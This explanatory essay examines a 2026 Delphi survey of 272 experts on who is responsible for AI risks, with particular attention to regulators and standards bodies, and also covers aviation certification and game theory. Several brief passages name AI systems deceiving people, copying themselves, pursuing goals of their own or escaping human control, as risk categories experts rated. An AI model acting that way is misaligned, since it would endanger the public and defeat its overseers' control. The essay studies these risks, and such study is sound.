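# What experts expect of standards bodies and regulators on catastrophic AI risk

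## What standards bodies and regulators do, and how expert panels are run

A standards body writes agreed technical or management requirements, usually through committees and usually without power to enforce them. A regulator is a public authority with legal power to supervise companies and enforce rules on them. Both now work on artificial intelligence (AI), and many people who study the technology's dangers look to them to prevent the worst outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) polled 272 AI experts, who placed most of the responsibility for addressing AI risks on the companies that build general-purpose AI and on "governance actors", a single category that includes governments, regulators and standards bodies.

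Standards bodies and regulators include any entity that creates or enforces laws, regulations, standards or guidelines for AI. The category includes a committee that drafts a testing procedure as well as an agency that can fine a company.

### Four jobs

Regulation needs people to write requirements, make them binding, check whether companies comply, and punish those that don't.

A standards body can write a requirement but can't oblige anyone to follow it. The American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) sets out the definitions in the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, under which compliance with a standard is voluntary and compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory. The two may contain the same sentences. A legislature or regulator has to act to give a standard legal force, for instance by copying its text into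 law or by accepting compliance with it as proof that a company has met a more general legal duty.

Checking is usually called conformity assessment. The International Trade Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, defines this as determining whether a product meets a technical regulation or standard, and includes laboratory testing and certification. Private laboratories and certifiers do much of this work, so a product can pass without any public official having looked at it. Punishment is mostly left to the state. A private certifier can withdraw its certificate, but this matters only where the law or customers require one.

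In aviation, different organisations do these jobs. For example, the standard for airborne software, DO-178, comes from RTCA, a private non-profit association in the United States whose committees draw heavily on industry. According to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*, the association published the first version in 1981 and the current one, DO-178C, in 2011; a European association, EUROCAE, publishes the counterpart. The standard sorts software into levels according to how bad a failure would be, and calls for the most evidence where a failure could bring down the aircraft. RTCA cannot make manufacturers follow the standard.

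The legal force comes from the airworthiness regulations, which a new type of aircraft must satisfy before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, will certify it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance with those regulations. A manufacturer that chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. Under *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), issued by the European regulator, EASA, an alternative method must give an equivalent level of software safety and have the agency's approval. DO-178C is therefore legally voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't use it must persuade the regulator that its own method is as good.

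The FAA then reviews the manufacturer's evidence before certifying the aircraft. The agency's *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* page lists a standing order called "Software Approval Guidelines". The FAA also authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to make findings on its behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process and was certified. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control program had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA grounded the type in March 2019 and did not let it fly again until November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that the company had misled FAA staff about the program. Boeing agreed to a criminal penalty of $243.6 million in a deal that deferred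 prosecution. The charge was for deceiving the regulator, not for departing from DO-178C. Even when the standard is sound, an inspector who depends on the company for information can miss a lot.

### The bodies that recur

Five institutions often come up in discussions of AI risk, and four of them cannot order an AI developer to do anything.

The worldwide standards committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. ISO says SC 42 was created in 2017 and lists ANSI as its secretariat. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, records SC 42's first meeting in April 2018. Its members are countries, and each has one vote, according to *AI Overview*, a set of slides by the committee's chair, Diab. SC 42's European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, which writes standards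 to support the European Union's AI Act.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, publishes voluntary guidance such as its AI Risk Management Framework. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and works with developers by agreement. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, does similar testing and research. Other governments have set up similar bodies, and the general name for them is "AI security or safety institute".

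The exception is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, backed by the Commission's legal powers.

### Catastrophe, capacity and authority

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of more than one million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or equivalent damage to society. This follows the threshold Saeri and colleagues gave their panel, which counted, for example, a global collapse of democracy or the loss of power across several countries as equivalent damage. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it tenfold after six experts who tested the survey thought it was too low, since some estimates already put current damage above that amount.

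A scale of this kind has to treat different kinds of harm as equal, and Saeri and colleagues concede that it may do so badly. They suggest that a lasting authoritarian takeover might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts can give the same probability of "catastrophe" with quite different disasters in mind. Thresholds also differ widely between studies, so a probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret without its threshold. One forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues use for comparison set its threshold at 800 million deaths and, as expected, produced much lower probabilities. In aviation software, the loss of a single airliner is "catastrophic".

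General-purpose AI means models that can do many different kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They are also called foundation models, because other companies build products on them. A general-purpose AI developer is a company or other entity that creates such models. A firm that makes only a tool for reading X-rays is a specialised developer, not a general-purpose one.

An overseer needs both capacity and authority. Capacity is the staff, skill, money, equipment and access a body needs to do its job. It is close to what Saeri and colleagues call "capability", the specialised skills and resources needed to address a risk. Authority is the legal power to demand information, impose requirements, stop conduct or punish. A body can easily have one without the other. The UK AI Security Institute has people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, but it can't compel a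 company to hand the model over. A regulator might have full legal powers but employ nobody who can tell a good safety test from a poor one. More money would help that regulator but do little for the Institute, which needs a change in the law.

### How a Delphi panel works

No AI system has yet killed a million people, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely this is or which safeguards prevent it. Researchers who want an estimate have to ask experts, and the easy way to do that, holding a meeting, has well-known faults. Jones (1995) observes in *Qualitative Research*, a guide to consensus methods in medicine, that one person or a coalition of interests commonly dominates a committee, and that members are often unwilling to retract a position they have taken in public, even when it has been shown to be false.

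A Delphi study gathers expert judgments without a face-to-face meeting. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (MacFarlane and Zierhut, 2025) traces the method to the 1950s and lists four defining features: the panellists do not know who the others are, they answer the same questions more than once, the researchers send them a summary of the group's answers between rounds, and the final result is a statistic, usually an average with a measure of spread. According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, the feedback is meant to convey the views of the whole panel and not just those of "the vocal few".

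In the classic form, the first round asks open questions, and the researchers turn the replies into a list of statements. Where a literature already exists, many researchers skip this round and draft the statements themselves, which risks missing unpublished ideas. In the second round, each panellist scores every statement. In the third, panellists see how the group scored and may change their own answers. If they still disagree too much, the researchers can repeat the third round.

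Jones reproduces a form from one such study, on what would happen if British hospitals employed fewer junior doctors. One statement was that hospital mortality would rise. A star marked the panellist's previous score on a scale from 0 (total disagreement) to 9 (total agreement). Beneath each number was the percentage of the panel that had chosen it; for example, 5% chose 0, 18% chose 5, 18% chose 6 and 12% chose 9. Researchers then asked whether the panellist wanted to change their score in light of these percentages. Researchers may also ask panellists with extreme scores to explain them in writing, and these explanations often contain the interesting material.

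Agreement here can mean that panellists agree with a statement or that they agree with each other. A panel may be nearly unanimous that one danger is small, but badly split over another danger with a high average score. The average alone does not show how much the panellists disagree.

Delphi suits AI for much the same reasons as it suits medicine. Saeri and colleagues chose it because empirical data on many AI risks are limited and the field changes quickly. It is also cheap, and panels can be large and international because nobody has to travel. But its orderly procedure and numerical results encourage people to trust it more than they should, and critics have challenged the method for half a century.

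In *Delphi Critique*, Harold Sackman argued that the apparent consensus in these studies is manipulated group suggestion, and that in most cases experts' opinions were indistinguishable from those of laymen. Jones replies that many of Sackman's criticisms applied to bad studies, not to the method itself. This seems fair for vague questions and careless choice of experts, which a competent team can avoid, but less convincing for group pressure. MacFarlane and Zierhut report evidence that the minority in a Delphi panel moves towards the majority even when the majority is wrong. A panellist who sees only the group's average doesn't learn the others' reasons, so any change of score at that point is probably due more to group pressure than to argument. Showing panellists each other's reasons, as Saeri and colleagues did, should help, but reading them takes time and panellists get tired. Late in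 a long study, some side with the majority just to finish.

Dropouts also make it hard to interpret a rise in agreement between the first round and the last. People may have changed their minds, or dissenters may have stopped answering, and the final figures look the same either way.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as consensus, as MacFarlane and Zierhut note. One review they cite found 33 different tests for it in 126 studies. Another team applied 25 published definitions to several existing sets of Delphi data and found that, depending on the definition, anywhere from none of the items to 84% of them reached consensus. A report that "experts agreed" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the researchers used and whether they chose it before they saw the answers. Jones warns that the exact composition of a panel can also affect the results. He suggests running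 further panels with a different mix of people, but few research teams have the resources to do so.

A good study could fix all of these problems and still have the main limitation. Agreement among experts is evidence of what they believe, but it doesn't prove them right. Jones warns that a panel may arrive at "collective ignorance rather than wisdom". The only real test is to compare the panel's answers with what later happens, and he cites the opinion polls before the 1992 British election, which misjudged the result. That test is hard to run for AI catastrophes, because if a panel gives a disaster a 10% chance within five years and none occurs, the estimate may still have been sound.

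Some of what panels say about AI cannot be tested against later events, even in principle. Events can give weak evidence about how likely an AI system is to help cause a million deaths, but whether a regulator ought to be the one to prevent those deaths is partly a question about duty, which no event will settle. On questions of duty, the panel's written reasons are more useful than its average score, because a reader can at least weigh an argument.

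## How 272 experts assigned responsibility for AI risks

Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to estimate how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm of a given size, and to rate how responsible different actors are for dealing with it. The experts assigned far less responsibility to the people they thought most vulnerable than to developers and governance actors.

### The panel and its task

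The 272 experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272, 269 had the work experience and 228 met both conditions.

Saeri and colleagues invited people from a database they had built from conference lists, publications and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also recruited through professional networks and a public form on which anyone could nominate themselves. They could measure the response rate only for the database and the nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. If those 163 include everyone who joined by those routes, the other 109 of the 272 panellists (40%) came through the networks or the public form.

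The 24 risks come from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI-designed weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The list also includes "governance failure", where regulation and oversight fail to keep pace with AI. Governance actors contribute heavily to this problem and are also the obvious people to fix it.

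Experts gave detailed ratings only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency (the difficulty of explaining how an AI system reached a decision).

The experts rated seven kinds of actor for each risk: general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers (organisations that build AI into their products or use it internally), infrastructure providers (suppliers of computing power, cloud services or data), governance actors, users, and affected stakeholders. An affected stakeholder, such as a job applicant rejected by a screening tool, may never use the AI system.

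The responsibility scale had five points: 1 (not at all responsible), 2 (minimally), 3 (moderately), 4 (highly) and 5 (primarily responsible). The definition of responsibility combined obligation, capability and causal influence, but each expert gave a single overall rating. Vulnerability, rated on a similar five-point scale, meant how exposed an actor is to AI systems and how badly it would suffer if the harm occurred.

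In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could explain their reasons. In October, they saw charts of the other experts' ratings, along with their anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

Two details of the procedure affect how much we can learn from the later rounds. Panellists saw a summary above the full comments, and the example that Saeri and colleagues reproduce is labelled "AI-Generated Summary". A busy panellist may have read only the summary, in which case a point it left out had little chance of changing their rating. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers automatically. This saved effort, but an unchanged rating might come from someone who had reconsidered and kept their answer or from someone who had clicked through.

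Some experts changed their ratings. One raised governance actors to "highly responsible" for AI systems that work worse for some groups than for others, arguing that nobody else can make testing compulsory. Another raised their rating for privacy because most users have learned to skip the terms and conditions. The main text gives only the final ratings, though, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement already existed in September.

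### Who the panel held responsible

General-purpose developers received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all 24 risks, and governance actors did on most. In their comments, the experts favoured prevention at the source, before a model reaches millions of users, and several added that developers won't do enough of this unless forced to.

Saeri and colleagues often shorten this result to "primary responsibility", which is the label for a rating of 5 only. A median of 4 means the middle expert considered governance actors highly responsible, and another actor could still be rated higher. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, which Saeri and colleagues don't name in the text. The ratings for individual risks appear in a chart, so "4 to 5" describes the list as a whole and is not a specific score for weapons or dangerous capabilities.

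Affected stakeholders received ratings of 2 to 3 for most risks. According to the results section, users were rated moderately responsible at most, but the discussion section describes them as moderately to highly responsible for many risks. Infrastructure providers also received comparatively low ratings, although large models can't be trained without them.

The vulnerability ratings were very different. Users and affected stakeholders had medians of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk. General-purpose and specialised developers typically had medians of 3 to 4, mainly because they might face lawsuits, damage to their reputation or action by regulators. Infrastructure providers had a median of 2 on most risks.

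Some panellists understood vulnerability differently. One objected that when an AI system is attacked, the vulnerable party is the developer or deployer, even if the user ends up harmed. Another doubted that the public was extremely vulnerable to AI falsehoods, since television news and other sources already mislead people and more falsehood might change little. Neither objection would reverse the overall pattern.

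According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, the panellist Andrew Gamino-Cheong, co-founder of the AI governance company Trustible, considered this imbalance one of the study's most striking conclusions. But a gap between the people who may be hurt and the people who must prevent the harm is normal, since airline passengers don't inspect engines and patients don't run drug trials. Saeri and colleagues make the same comparison. They note that other dangerous industries close the gap with compulsory standards, enforcement, liability and low public tolerance for risk, and they worry that these are new or missing for AI.

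Saeri and colleagues describe the result as moral hazard, economists' term for when one party takes a risk and another bears the harm. A developer that delays a model to make it safer falls behind its competitors, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Unless an outside body places the same burden on all developers, each has a reason to do less than it should. Governance actors could change this through regulation, liability, compulsory insurance or disclosure rules. But competition also gives companies a reason to lobby for weaker rules, so Saeri and colleagues fear that safeguards could weaken among both developers and governance actors, the two groups with the most responsibility.

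The argument is plausible, but the ratings alone don't establish it. A panel on aviation safety might well rate passengers as vulnerable and manufacturers and regulators as responsible, even though that industry's rules mostly work. The case for new AI rules depends on what rules exist now and how well they work, neither of which the survey measured. The web page for the study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, obscures this limitation by presenting the need for rules and enforcement as an implication that the experts point to. Some panellists did write in their comments that rules and enforcement are needed, but the survey never asked the panel which measures to adopt.

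### What counted as consensus

Saeri and colleagues mark some ratings as consensus but define consensus in three ways. All three definitions require at least 90% of raters to be within one point of the median. The main text also requires more than 60% to have chosen the median itself, while a supplement sets that figure at more than 50%. The chart captions include only the 90% requirement.

These three panels of 100 imaginary raters show the difference. In each panel, the median rating is 4 ("highly responsible") and nobody chooses 1.

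| Panel | Chose 2 | Chose 3 | Chose 4 | Chose 5 | Within one point of the median | Consensus under the main text | Under the supplement | Under the captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12 | 65 | 20 | 97 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 5 | 20 | 55 | 20 | 95 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 6 | 30 | 34 | 30 | 94 | No | No | Yes |

Most people would say that panel A agrees. Panel C is split almost evenly among "moderately", "highly" and "primarily" responsible, but it still counts as consensus under the threshold given in the captions. When the median is 4, three of the five possible answers are within one point of it, so about 60% of random answers would fall in that range. Saeri and colleagues call their threshold conservative, which is fair for the version in the main text but hard to defend for the one in the captions.

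The scale also affects how often ratings reach consensus. Because 5 is the highest answer, a median of 5 requires at least 51 of 100 raters to choose 5, which automatically meets the supplement's 50% condition. A median of 3 can occur with only 35 raters choosing 3 and the rest on either side. This may partly explain why consensus was so much more common at the top of the scale. On vulnerability, 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 reached consensus, against 14% of those with a median of 3. The scale can't be the whole explanation, because only answers of 4 and 5 are within one point of a median of 5, which makes the 90% condition harder to meet. So the panel probably did agree more about the extreme cases.

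For governance actors, a consensus mark next to a median of 4 guarantees that no more than one expert in ten rated them minimally responsible or less. It doesn't guarantee that a majority chose the same rating unless the stricter rule applied. The text claims consensus on most of the ratings for general-purpose developers, but says only that the ratings for governance actors were consistently high.

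### How likely the panel thought a catastrophe was

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts how likely the harms were, since the responsibility ratings would matter less if the panel thought the harms remote. Each expert divided 100 points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the five years to 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

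The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. The second column shows how many experts claimed expertise in each risk, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
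| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means an AI system's own abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or spreading copies of itself. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do damage. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could fit either category. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between developers or states that tempts them to release unsafe systems.

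The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

The severity score behind the ranking is an average of five severity levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by their probabilities. *Severity × Likelihood*, a page from MIT FutureTech, the research group where several of the authors work, gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic, which scores 2.55. Risks with the same score can have quite different chances of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both scored 3.49, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe five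 percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities.

The 21.5% is an average of experts' beliefs, which nobody has checked against a record of events. An average can also hide a split. If 80 of 100 experts said 5% and the other 20 said 87.5%, the mean would be 21.5%, though none of them would hold that view. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts did disagree most sharply about how much probability to give to catastrophe. The confidence interval shows how far the mean might shift with a different sample of similar experts, not whether such experts tend to be right.

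The figures for different risks also cannot be combined, because the risks overlap and would probably occur together. Treating 18 risks as independent, each with a 10% chance, would give a probability of about 85% that at least one catastrophe happens by 2030 (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but the panel never made that estimate.

A catastrophe also need not involve any deaths. MIT FutureTech explains that when a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use whichever reached the highest level. A financial loss of $100 billion was therefore enough. One panellist, writing about false information, put the catastrophic level at $20 billion, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years, and thought scams worldwide already cost far more than that. Others will have pictured an engineered pandemic, and the average combines all their answers.

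Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and probably require action. They cite guidelines from the US Bureau of Reclamation on dam safety and from the US Army Corps of Engineers on tolerable risk. Dam engineers can base their probabilities on past failures and measurements of the structure, which are better evidence than a panel's opinions about AI. Still, a dam regulator would ignore the danger only if the panel's estimates were far too high.

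The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities suggests that the experts thought ordinary measures would help a good deal. It doesn't show that they expected the help to come from regulators, because the mitigation scenario covered efforts by organisations and governments together. The scenario also named no policies, because Saeri and colleagues didn't want to tie the experts to one package. One expert may have imagined licensing by a public authority and another better testing inside companies. The risks with the highest starting figures also had the most room to fall.

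### Regulators and standards bodies as one category

The study doesn't show whether the experts expected more from regulators or from standards bodies, because they rated both, together with governments, as a single group called governance actors. An expert who would have given regulators a 5 and standards bodies a 3 had to choose one number, and probably based it on whichever actor came to mind first.

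The comments suggest that by "governance actors" the experts usually meant the state. The expert who raised the rating on unequal performance called governance actors "the only entities with authority to establish binding standards". Another wrote that they are responsible for protecting the public through regulation and enforcement. A committee that writes voluntary standards can do neither on its own. The high ratings are therefore fairly good evidence that the panel wanted governments and regulators to act, but weaker evidence of what it expected from standards bodies.

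Saeri and colleagues wanted a short set of actors with distinct roles and no overlap, and based it on US and Australian government standards. They accept that some categories may combine dissimilar actors, and give the example of infrastructure providers, which include suppliers of data and suppliers of computing power. The same criticism applies at least as strongly to governance actors. Splitting that category would have required two more ratings per risk from each panellist, one for responsibility and one for vulnerability. This would have added a real burden to a long survey, but an acceptable one given how much the conclusions rely on this group.

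The survey also didn't ask which mitigations would work, which ones governments or companies should adopt, or what they would cost. An expert could rate governance actors as primarily responsible for stopping AI-enabled weapons and still believe they have little hope of doing it. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study of mitigations to fill this gap.

### Who was asked

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about AI than those who don't. This panel had a second selection bias, since most experts rated only the risks they work on, and people tend to work on problems they think are serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) do.

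They reply that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack, and that the panel's figures are broadly within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. That is a wide margin. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, would still be within it if the platforms' figure were 2.15%, and a government might respond very differently to those two numbers. The comparative findings are safer to rely on than the absolute ones, because a panel that overestimates every risk can still be right about which are worse.

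All the experts, whatever their field, named the three risks that concerned them most, which partly checks the severity rankings. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, named by 26.8%, while 23.5% named power centralisation. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth at 21.6%. These risks therefore still rank high when experts from other fields are included, although no risk was named by as many as a third of the panel. Overreliance on AI rose from 20th by severity to eighth by concern. There is no similar check for responsibility, because only experts in each field rated it.

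The choice of experts may also have raised the ratings of governance actors. A record of research on AI governance was one way to qualify, and 155 of the 272 experts (57%) claimed expertise in governance failure, more than for any other risk except lack of transparency. People who study regulation may expect more of it than engineers who build AI products do. The effect could be small, because the experts rated developers at least as highly, but the published figures don't rule it out.

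Few panellists worked for the bodies that the panel held most responsible. Of the 227 who named a type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. MIT notes that the panel included experts from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, but 12 government employees are too few to show what officials as a group think, particularly when split by field. Outsiders have less reason to excuse these bodies from their duties, but they are also less likely to know what an inspector or a standards committee can do in a year.

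Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe, 17 were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa. People's expectations of regulators depend partly on the regulators they have lived with, so the ratings may not apply in countries with weaker or much stronger agencies. Saeri and colleagues say they tried to recruit a diverse group, but that it doesn't perfectly represent the world's experts. The panel was 68% male, which they say is common in AI research, where men have made up as much as 90% of some surveys.

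Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank reviewed the design but had no influence on how the data were collected, analysed, interpreted or reported. A bank that uses AI systems built by others has an interest in seeing responsibility placed on developers and regulators, and the panel ranked finance among the most vulnerable sectors. Two of the bank's employees are among the paper's 188 authors, many of whom served as panellists, but two people could hardly have shifted the medians of a panel this size. The five core researchers declare no competing interests and say that no author with such interests helped design the study or analyse its findings.

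## What it means to hold an overseer responsible

A regulator can be responsible for a disaster because it had a duty to prevent it, because it could have prevented it, or because its own mistakes helped cause it. Saeri and colleagues call these obligation, capability and causal influence. Each expert gave a single rating covering all three, so a high score for governance actors doesn't show which kind of responsibility the expert had in mind.

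### Obligation, capability and causal influence

In the survey, obligation meant how far an actor should take the lead in addressing a risk. Capability meant how far the actor has the specialised skills and resources to do so. Causal influence meant how far the actor "causes or contributes to the harms".

Saeri and colleagues define causal influence differently in the survey than elsewhere in their paper. Their introduction attributes it to whoever allows a harm by failing to act, and their discussion of limitations attributes it to whoever would be pivotal if they did act. The difference hardly matters for a developer, since releasing a dangerous model counts under any of these definitions, but it matters a lot for a regulator. A regulator that failed to test the model neither built nor released it, so an expert who took the survey's wording literally would rate its causal influence low,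 while an expert who thinks that failing to prevent a harm contributes to it would rate that influence high.

Suppose a developer releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, in a country where the law requires a regulator to protect the public from such models. The regulator's obligation is high, but its capability may be low if it employs no biologists. Its causal influence depends on its powers, and is large if the developer needed its approval but small if the regulator learned about the model from the news.

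A standards body in the same country might have the opposite profile. Its obligation is weak because nobody has ordered it to protect the public. Its capability may be high because its committees can include engineers who design such tests professionally. Its causal influence is usually small because developers can ignore what it publishes. But if the committee writes a test that misses the dangerous ability, and the regulator accepts a pass as proof of safety, the committee has contributed a good deal to the harm.

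A single rating hides these differences. Imagine three experts who agree that a regulator deserves 5 for obligation, 2 for capability and 3 for causal influence. One averages the scores and answers 3. Another thinks obligation matters most and answers 5. The last thinks nobody can be responsible for what they can't do, and answers 2. Saeri and colleagues list the single rating among the study's limitations. They also think that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values and that more data would not resolve it.

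The definition of capability doesn't mention legal power, but the panellist who raised governance actors' rating for unequal performance counted enforcement powers as a capability, along with technical expertise and experience of regulating other fields. Including enforcement powers is sensible, but it favours regulators over standards bodies, and other experts may have read the definition more narrowly.

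Saeri and colleagues cite two philosophers, H. L. A. Hart and Nicole Vincent, for their three components. Hart separated four senses of "responsibility", which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. He illustrated them with a drunken sea captain. The captain is responsible for the ship's safety because that is his role, and for the ship's loss because his drinking caused it. He has liability responsibility if a court may punish him or make him pay, and capacity responsibility if he was sane enough to control what he did.

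Role responsibility corresponds to what the survey calls obligation, but nothing in the survey corresponds to liability. Saeri and colleagues did not ask who should pay or be punished, so an expert who gave governance actors a rating of 5 didn't necessarily want officials prosecuted or agencies sued.

Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* distinguishes six concepts and explains how they relate, to show where disputes about responsibility come from. One of them, outcome responsibility, is responsibility for a particular event, and it normally requires both a causal link and a duty. Any event has many causes, and people single out the actor who should have behaved differently. For example, nobody blames the post office for failing to test a dangerous model, because testing was not its job. So if causal influence means failing to prevent a harm, it already includes a judgment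 about duty, and an expert who used that definition counted duty twice.

### The comparison with judges

When rating fraud and scams, one panellist kept governance actors at "minimally responsible" although others rated them higher. The panellist wrote that calling them responsible for AI risks is like saying that "judges are responsible for crimes being committed". A judge, a criminal and a maker of lock picks have different kinds of responsibility. In almost all cases, the governance actor's job is to require someone else to address the risk and to hold that party responsible. If the governance actor were responsible too, a higher governor would have to hold it responsible, and so on without end. The panellist did accept that governance actors have some duties of their own, such as making sure governments are well informed.

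Regulators don't commit fraud, as the objection says, but an actor can have an obligation to deal with a problem it did not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone saying that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine. The speaker means that the country ought to adopt certain policies, and need not think that it caused the war. The experts were rating responsibility for addressing each risk, and a regulator can address a risk by forcing a developer to test its model.

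A regulator is more like a building inspector than a judge. Judges wait for cases to reach them, whereas a regulator can write rules before anyone has done harm, inspect companies and, under some laws, refuse approval. If an inspector approves a building without visiting it and the building collapses, the inspector is responsible for the approval, and the builder is no less responsible for the bad work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates prospective responsibility, such as the duties of a role, from retrospective responsibility, in which others judge a person for past actions. The inspector had a prospective responsibility to visit the site and is retrospectively responsible for not going.

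The endless series of governors is less of a problem in practice, because legislatures question regulators, courts review their decisions, and voters can replace the legislators. Judges give reasons for their rulings, which higher courts can overturn. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that responsibility in its basic sense is the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. Following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, he thinks traditional accounts dwell too much on blame. On this view, a regulator that lets a model onto the market should be able to say why, even if the decision was correct. It's harder to get an explanation from a standards committee, where dozens of people may have agreed on a text that none of them would have written alone.

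Other panellists, commenting on different risks, gave reasons to rate governance actors higher. One, writing about unequal performance, argued that only these bodies can bind everyone, that market incentives had failed to correct biased algorithms, and that missing or inadequate rules directly enable companies to deploy biased systems. Another, writing about AI systems that pursue their own goals, thought that only governance actors could efficiently defuse a race between developers, particularly an international one, and impose strong safety requirements on the most advanced models.

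Both replies work for governments and regulators but not for standards bodies. Not every panellist agreed that stopping a race takes a government. One thought there were "very easy things industry can do" to cool it. For example, developers could form a mutual (an insurance company owned by its customers) and use it to police one another, share safety research and set minimum standards. Governments would only have to nudge them. The panellist was less sure this would work internationally.

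### Why a developer might skip a safeguard

Whether companies can police themselves depends on what each gains by cheating. Saeri and colleagues give as examples a developer that restricts dangerous capabilities and one that protects its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Each developer pays for its own precaution, and rivals that skip it can release sooner and take that developer's customers.

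In a hypothetical example, two developers are each deciding whether to use a safeguard that costs $100 million. If only one uses it, the other wins $200 million of its rival's business. Each developer that uses it spares the public $500 million in expected harm, none of which the developers would have to pay for. The table shows one developer's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with both skipping the safeguard.

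| | Rival uses the safeguard | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses the safeguard | −100 | −300 |
| Developer skips it | +200 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is $300 million better off if it skips the safeguard. The rival has the same incentive, so both skip it, and the public bears $1 billion in expected harm that $200 million would have prevented. If a law required both to use the safeguard, neither would lose customers to the other.

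In this version the developers would oppose such a law, because each does better when both skip the safeguard (0) than when both use it (−100). This is the moral hazard that Saeri and colleagues describe. The result changes if an accident would also hurt the industry, for instance by turning the public against AI. If each skipped safeguard costs each developer $75 million in expected losses from this harm, each loses $150 million when both skip and $100 million when both comply. In this collective-action problem, each developer would still gain by skipping its own safeguard, but both would be better off under a rule that bound them equally.

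The proposal for a mutual insurer makes sense only in this second situation, where developers want a rule but have no way to enforce it. The mutual would also need a penalty that members couldn't escape by leaving. A government could supply one, for example by barring uninsured companies from selling their models, but that would be a larger intervention than a small nudge.

Developers might face much worse than a bad year for the industry. A panellist who commented on governance failure wrote that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI capable of automating the whole economy, but would never be held liable for the casualties if that AI escaped human control or caused human extinction. Every developer therefore has a reason to hurry and to spend too little on safety, and each company's recklessness endangers the staff of the others.

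The argument is weakest where customers can see and value safety. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it has little reason to pay more for one that is less useful to terrorists. Competition may therefore produce a fair amount of the safety that customers value and very little protection against misuse, which matters more for catastrophic risk.

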